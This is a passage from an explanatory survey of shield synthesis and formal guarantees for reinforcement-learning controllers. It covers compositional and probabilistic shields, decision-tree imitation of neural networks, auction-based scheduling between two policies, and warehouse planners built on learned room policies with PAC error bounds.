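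The computation is slow because the number of possible sets can grow exponentially with the number of states. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) report that computing a shield for a maze with only 257 states took 6,314 seconds. They divide a model into overlapping parts, compute a shield for each part, and allow an action only if every part's shield allows it. This cut the time for the maze to 1,504 seconds. They report that the method can handle models two orders of magnitude larger, but their table of computing times shows a smaller gain among models whose full size is known. Of these, the largest they solved whole has 10,368 states, and the largest they solved in parts has 49,235.

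### Changing the interference while the system runs

Pranger's 2020 traffic shields changed whenever the program revised its model of the junction. Tappler et al. (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, start with less knowledge, so they learn the model's states as well as its probabilities before computing shields by Jansen's method. The STARs method of Anand and colleagues lets an operator adjust how much a shield interferes without recomputing it.

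Their shields adjust the probabilities with which a controller picks its actions. Before the system runs, a program solves a game similar to those used for safety shields and marks three kinds of action. Unsafe actions must never occur. Actions of the second kind are harmless if taken occasionally but must eventually stop. Actions of the third kind lead towards a goal and are marked in groups. The system must keep taking some action from each group as long as it keeps returning to the states where that group is available.

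At run time, the shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero. It counts how many chances to move towards the goal the system has missed since it last took one, and adds this count, multiplied by the enforcement parameter γ, to the probability of each action in the group. It subtracts γ times the number of past uses from the probability of each action that must eventually stop. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1, drops any action whose probability is at or below a small cut-off θ, and rescales again.

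Suppose a controller stays where it is with probability 0.8 and moves towards the goal with probability 0.2. Let γ, the weight added to the goal action after each missed chance, be 0.1, and let θ, the cut-off, also be 0.1. After ten missed chances, the goal action's weight has risen from 0.2 to 1.2, and its probability is 1.2/2, or 60%. After 70, the probability of staying has fallen to 0.8/8, which equals the cut-off, so the system is certain to move. With γ = 1, this takes seven missed chances. Once the system moves, the count of missed chances returns to zero.

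This gives the kind of guarantee that the 2019 junction lacked. If a green light for the east road were such a goal action, no car there could wait forever, whatever the queue-balancing score. Anand and colleagues adapt Avni's idea of an average interference cost. They prove that when the rule contains only goals of this kind, suitable values of γ and θ make the average cost as small as the designer likes, but the system then has to wait longer between visits to the goal.

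They name the 2019 shield as the closest earlier work and list its limits: its enforcement parameter is fixed, it doesn't use the controller's probabilities, and its specification can't change during a run. They did not test the two side by side because the 2019 program was not publicly available. The fixed parameter is probably the easiest limit to overcome. Each value of λ requires solving a new game, but the tables are small, so an engineer could store several and switch between them. The 2019 theorem covers using each table on its own, but not switching between them.

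Anand and colleagues computed shields for a simulated kitchen with up to 2.2 million states in about an hour. Their most practical test used a simulated lunar lander. The controller had learned to land safely but not on any particular spot, and the shield was meant to make it land on a helipad. In 200 runs, the lander reached the pad 10.5% of the time without a shield, 31% with a safety shield that only kept it from leaving the area or landing elsewhere, and 87% with a shield that used a well-chosen γ. The researchers computed the shield on a 60-by-60 grid that recorded the lander's position but not its speed or angle, so the liveness theorem does not apply to the full simulation.

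## Avni's other routes to guarantees, 2020 to 2026

A shield leaves the learned controller in place and has to run beside it for as long as the system operates. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and two colleagues (2020) instead tried using synthesis to build the controller that runs the plant, with the learned controller only giving advice. They want formal guarantees because, they argue, a system that people use must be trustworthy, meaning provably correct or at the very least predictable, and trained systems are neither. This is too strong as a description, because people use plenty of software that nobody has proved correct, but it is easier to accept as a requirement for controllers whose mistakes can hurt someone.

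Synthesis provides a proof but works only on fairly small models. Its controllers are designed for the worst case, so they tend to perform worse on average than learned ones.

### A controller that takes advice

Formal tools are hard to apply to neural networks, which are large and calculate with real numbers instead of true-or-false values. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore imitate the network with decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in a command, and a forest is a group of trees that vote. They run the trained network for many steps, record each state with the command the network chose, and fit the trees to these pairs using standard software. They call the network "the wizard" and the trees "the magic book". The approach assumes that the network is redundant enough for a much smaller model to capture what it has learned.

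Synthesis then solves a game between the plant and the new controller. In each round, the plant player reveals which branch of the tree the current state belongs to, and therefore which command the tree recommends. The controller player earns a point for following the recommendation but may pick another command. Among the strategies that meet the specification, synthesis looks for the one that guarantees the most points.

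A point for agreement is much like the 2019 penalty for interference with its sign reversed, but no weight λ balances it against the specification, so no number of points can outweigh a violation. The proof covers every run that the model of the plant allows, however badly the trees imitate the network, so poor trees make the controller less effective but still correct. Agreement is only a proxy for performance, because the game counts every departure from the advice equally, although one may lose a passenger and another may do no harm.

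The paper's test case is a taxi that collects passengers on a 10-by-10 grid. Three passengers wait on the grid, and each reappears in a random place after the taxi collects them, which makes almost 10⁸ states. The researchers trained the network only to collect passengers, but the synthesised controllers also had to reach a gas station every 30 steps. The table gives the average number of passengers collected in 1,000 steps.

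| Model | Imitating the network | Synthesised controller |
|---|---|---|
| One tree of depth 10 | 147 | 122 |
| Forest of 5 trees of depth 6 | 154 | 96 |
| 100 boosted trees of depth 10 | 158 | – |
| The network itself | 159 | – |

The drop from 159 to 122 overstates the loss caused by synthesis, because it includes detours to the gas station, which the network never makes. A traditional synthesised controller would refuel on time but collect no passengers, because its specification does not mention them. The forest imitated the network better than the single tree did but led to a worse controller, so close imitation evidently does not guarantee good advice for a controller with an extra task.

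The researchers also compared their controller with a shielded one, after adding a wall that was not there in training. With the shield, the taxi got stuck because the network kept outputting forbidden moves and the shield could only replace them with arbitrary ones. The synthesised controller got the taxi past the wall by steering towards squares, often near passengers, where the forest was "certain" of its command.

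Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call this task inherently impossible for a shield, which is true of one that enforces only safety and picks substitute actions arbitrarily. The 2019 shield picks them by looking ahead in a game, so a version with a penalty for distance from the nearest passenger might have led the taxi round the wall, if its abstraction were small enough to solve. Their evidence is also two example runs rather than a success rate. The other advantage they name is better supported, since their controller works without the network and so helps on small devices where running a network at every step is too slow.

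### Checking the trees instead of the network

The same trees can also model another agent. Suppose a bus has to travel between two stations on the grid without hitting the taxi. If the taxi may do anything, it can park at a station forever, and no bus controller can meet the specification. When the researchers assume that the taxi follows the trees, synthesis finds a controller. Here the guarantee does depend on good imitation, because the bus may hit the taxi if the taxi's network departs from the trees.

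Trees also make it practical to search for faults. Bounded model checking translates the search for a run of a fixed length with a given property into constraints, which an automatic solver then tries to satisfy. When the researchers tried this on the network, a query about runs of two steps had not finished after 20 minutes. With a forest of five trees, the solver found runs of six to nine steps in which the taxi first collected a passenger who was not the closest, taking less than half a second for each. Between 77% and 90% of these runs also occurred with the network in control. The method also found runs in which the taxi hit a wall or circled without collecting anyone, although neither fault had appeared in numerous simulations.

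Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that a search that finds no fault rules out a fault of that length only in the trees, and that the network may still have one. Trees that matched the network in every state would solve the problem, but they would probably be too large to analyse. The researchers suggest a weaker requirement, that the trees return a set of commands that always includes the network's choice, but they leave building such trees to future work.

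### Two policies and an auction

In a shielded system, the shield determines when to override the controller. *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023) instead uses an auction to choose which of two policies acts, a mechanism from Avni's research on bidding games. The policies have different goals but share one set of actions. At a traffic light, for example, one policy's goal might be to let as many cars through as possible, and the other's to keep the longest wait short.

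The two policies start with budgets that add up to 1. At every step, both bid at the same time, and the higher bidder chooses the next action and pays its bid to the other. An algorithm computes a threshold for each policy. A policy whose budget starts above its threshold is certain to reach its goal, whatever the other one does. If the thresholds add up to less than 1, the budgets can be split so that both policies start above their thresholds, and the combined system then achieves both goals.

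In one of the paper's examples, a path starts at point a and goes to b or e. From b it continues to c or d, and from e to f or g. The blue policy has to reach c, d or g, and the red policy has to reach d or f, so only d satisfies both. Blue's threshold is 1/4 and red's is 1/2. Suppose blue starts with 0.4 and red with 0.6.

Blue bids 1/4 at the start to move to b. Red bids nothing, because it can still reach its goal from either b or e. After the payment, blue has 0.15 and red has 0.85. Blue does not need to bid at b, since c and d both suit it. Red bids 1/2, wins and moves to d.

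A hostile policy in red's place could outbid blue at the start and move to e, but it would have to pay blue at least 1/4. Blue would then have more than half the money, enough to win the next auction and move to g. Fixed turns don't offer this protection, because if red always chose at a and blue at b and e, blue could move to c or g and red would miss its goal.

Neither policy needs to know the other's goal, so an engineer can replace one without changing the other. Bids can also vary with how much is at stake in each state, whereas the 2019 shield applies one λ throughout. But the thresholds sometimes add up to 1 or more even though a path to both goals exists. Avni and colleagues show that the thresholds can fall if each policy may assume that the other pursues its own goal rationally. This assumption always makes a solution possible on graphs where no point has more than two exits.

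These results apply to known, finite graphs without randomness, and to policies that an algorithm computes in advance. In *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives*, Avni, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) add that auctions cannot yet handle more than two goals. They replace the auction with a random choice of policy at each step, and note that some of the policies could come from reinforcement learning. Their proofs assume that each policy would achieve its own goal if it ran alone, which is usually the hard part to establish for a learned policy.

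Shabadi and Mallik (2026) brought auctions into reinforcement learning in *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives*. In their example, a robot feeds cats in a shelter, where requests for food appear and disappear as it works. Each request gets its own copy of a learned policy, which produces both an action and a bid. The highest bidder controls the robot for a fixed number of steps. Instead of giving the policies budgets, the method discourages exaggerated bids by reducing each bidder's reward in proportion to its bid.

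Shabadi and Mallik prove that under certain conditions the policy with the most to gain from control wins it. In one version, bids are whole numbers and only the winner pays. If each unit of a bid costs 0.1, and control is worth 5 to one policy and 4.8 to another, it is not worthwhile for the first to bid more than 50 or for the second to bid more than 48, so the first can outbid the second. The theorem requires that the difference in gains exceed the cost of one unit, that the bidding limit be high enough, and that the policies be in a pure Nash equilibrium, where each makes a definite bid and none would do better by changing it.

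This result establishes who controls the robot next, but not whether any cat gets fed. It also does not prove that training leads to an equilibrium, though Shabadi and Mallik offer experimental evidence that it does. In two Atari games and a grid version of the shelter, their method performed substantially better than a single policy trained for all goals together. Unlike the 2023 auctions, however, it does not guarantee that each goal is met.

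### Learned rooms and a synthesised planner

Avni returned to learned controllers with guarantees in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2025), which deals with larger environments. Its example is a robot that delivers a package in a warehouse full of moving forklifts and people. An engineer can easily map the rooms but cannot model everything that moves in them. Reinforcement learning can handle a single room, but it struggles with a long journey when the reward comes only at the end. The researchers therefore use learning inside the rooms and synthesis to plan the route.

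For each room and each exit, they train a policy in simulation to leave by that exit without a collision. A neural network maps each state to one of a finite number of summary states, called latent states, and the policy chooses an action based on the latent state alone. Training also estimates the probabilities of moving between latent states, which produces a small MDP that abstracts the room.

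This design removes the mismatch that limited the 2020 method, in which the researchers checked decision trees that might differ from the network. The policy they analyse here is the one that runs the robot, and the remaining error lies in the abstraction of the room. Delgrange and colleagues describe the 2020 method as having "no guarantees". That is fair for the match between the trees and the network, but there was a proof about the taxi's visits to the gas station.

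A synthesised planner then chooses an exit each time the robot enters a room. It has to remember which room the robot came from, because a policy that is safe from one door may lead to a collision from another. The researchers prove that the planner needs no other memory, and that they can find the best planner by solving an MDP whose size depends on the map and not on how complicated the rooms are.

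Each policy's value in a room is its probability of leaving by the intended exit without a collision, discounted so that slower success counts for less. These values multiply along a route. If one route crosses two rooms with values of 0.9, its product is 0.81. If another crosses three rooms with values of 0.95, its product is about 0.86, so the planner takes the three-room route. If the delivery target changes, the engineer can keep the policies and compute a new planner.

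The values come from the abstraction, so the researchers need to know how far they can be from the true ones. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Delgrange and colleagues give this bound for a single policy:

|V − V̄| ≤ L / (ξ(1 − γ))

V is the policy's value in the simulated room and V̄ is its value in the abstraction. The discount factor is γ, and ξ is the fraction of steps at which an episode ends and the simulation resets, so 1/ξ is the average length of an episode. L is the abstraction's average error in predicting the next latent state, taken over the states that the policy visits. If the abstraction gives two outcomes probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, the error for that step is 0.1.

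Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers estimate L by simulation. At each step, they note the probability that the abstraction assigned to what happened, then subtract the average of these numbers from 1. After at least −ln(δ)/(2ε²) steps, L is below the estimate plus ε with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 15,000 steps.

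The bound can be very loose. If an episode lasts 50 steps on average and γ is 0.99, the bound equals 5,000 times L. Showing that a value is correct to within 0.1 would require L to be at most 0.00002, and estimating L with a margin of half that size would take about 15 billion steps. Randomness also inflates the estimate. An abstraction that models a fair coin perfectly gives each result a probability of 1/2, so its estimated error is 1/2 although its true error is 0. Forklifts and people introduce such randomness, and they are also the reason a guarantee is desirable.

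The experiments showed that an abstraction can be much more accurate than the general bound guarantees. Delgrange and colleagues tested the method in a grid world and in an environment based on the video game Doom, where the robot receives images as input. Deep Q-learning, which had trained the 2019 traffic controller, struggled to find a policy even with extra rewards to guide it. The two-level controller reached the target with high probability, and the values predicted by the abstraction were close to the observed ones.

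In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) instead train each policy together with a certificate, a function of the state that gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching a target safely. They then combine the policies into one for the whole task. Delgrange and colleagues point out that this approach needs prior knowledge of how the plant behaves, while their own method needs only a simulator.

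Delgrange and colleagues also say that adding a shield to a policy that already has a guarantee might invalidate the guarantee, because the shield interferes with the policy. Their bound depends on L, which is an average over the states that the policy visits when it runs alone, and a shield may steer the robot into states where the abstraction is poor. An engineer could estimate L again with the shield in place, but would have to repeat this after every change to the shield.

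The main objection to formal guarantees is that they hold only for the model and specification they are given. PAC bounds partly address the dependence on the model. The 2019 shield came with no measure of how far its abstraction was from the real junction, whereas the 2025 method estimates its abstraction's error, so a bad abstraction produces a large bound. But the method compares the abstraction with a simulator, so the bound does not apply to a warehouse whose forklifts move differently from the simulated ones. The model also assumes that the positions of obstacles when the robot enters a room depend only on the door it uses, which is false if a forklift follows it from room to room. The bounds do not address errors in the specification. If the engineer forgets to list blocking a fire exit among the bad states, a robot that blocks one on its way to the target still counts as a success.
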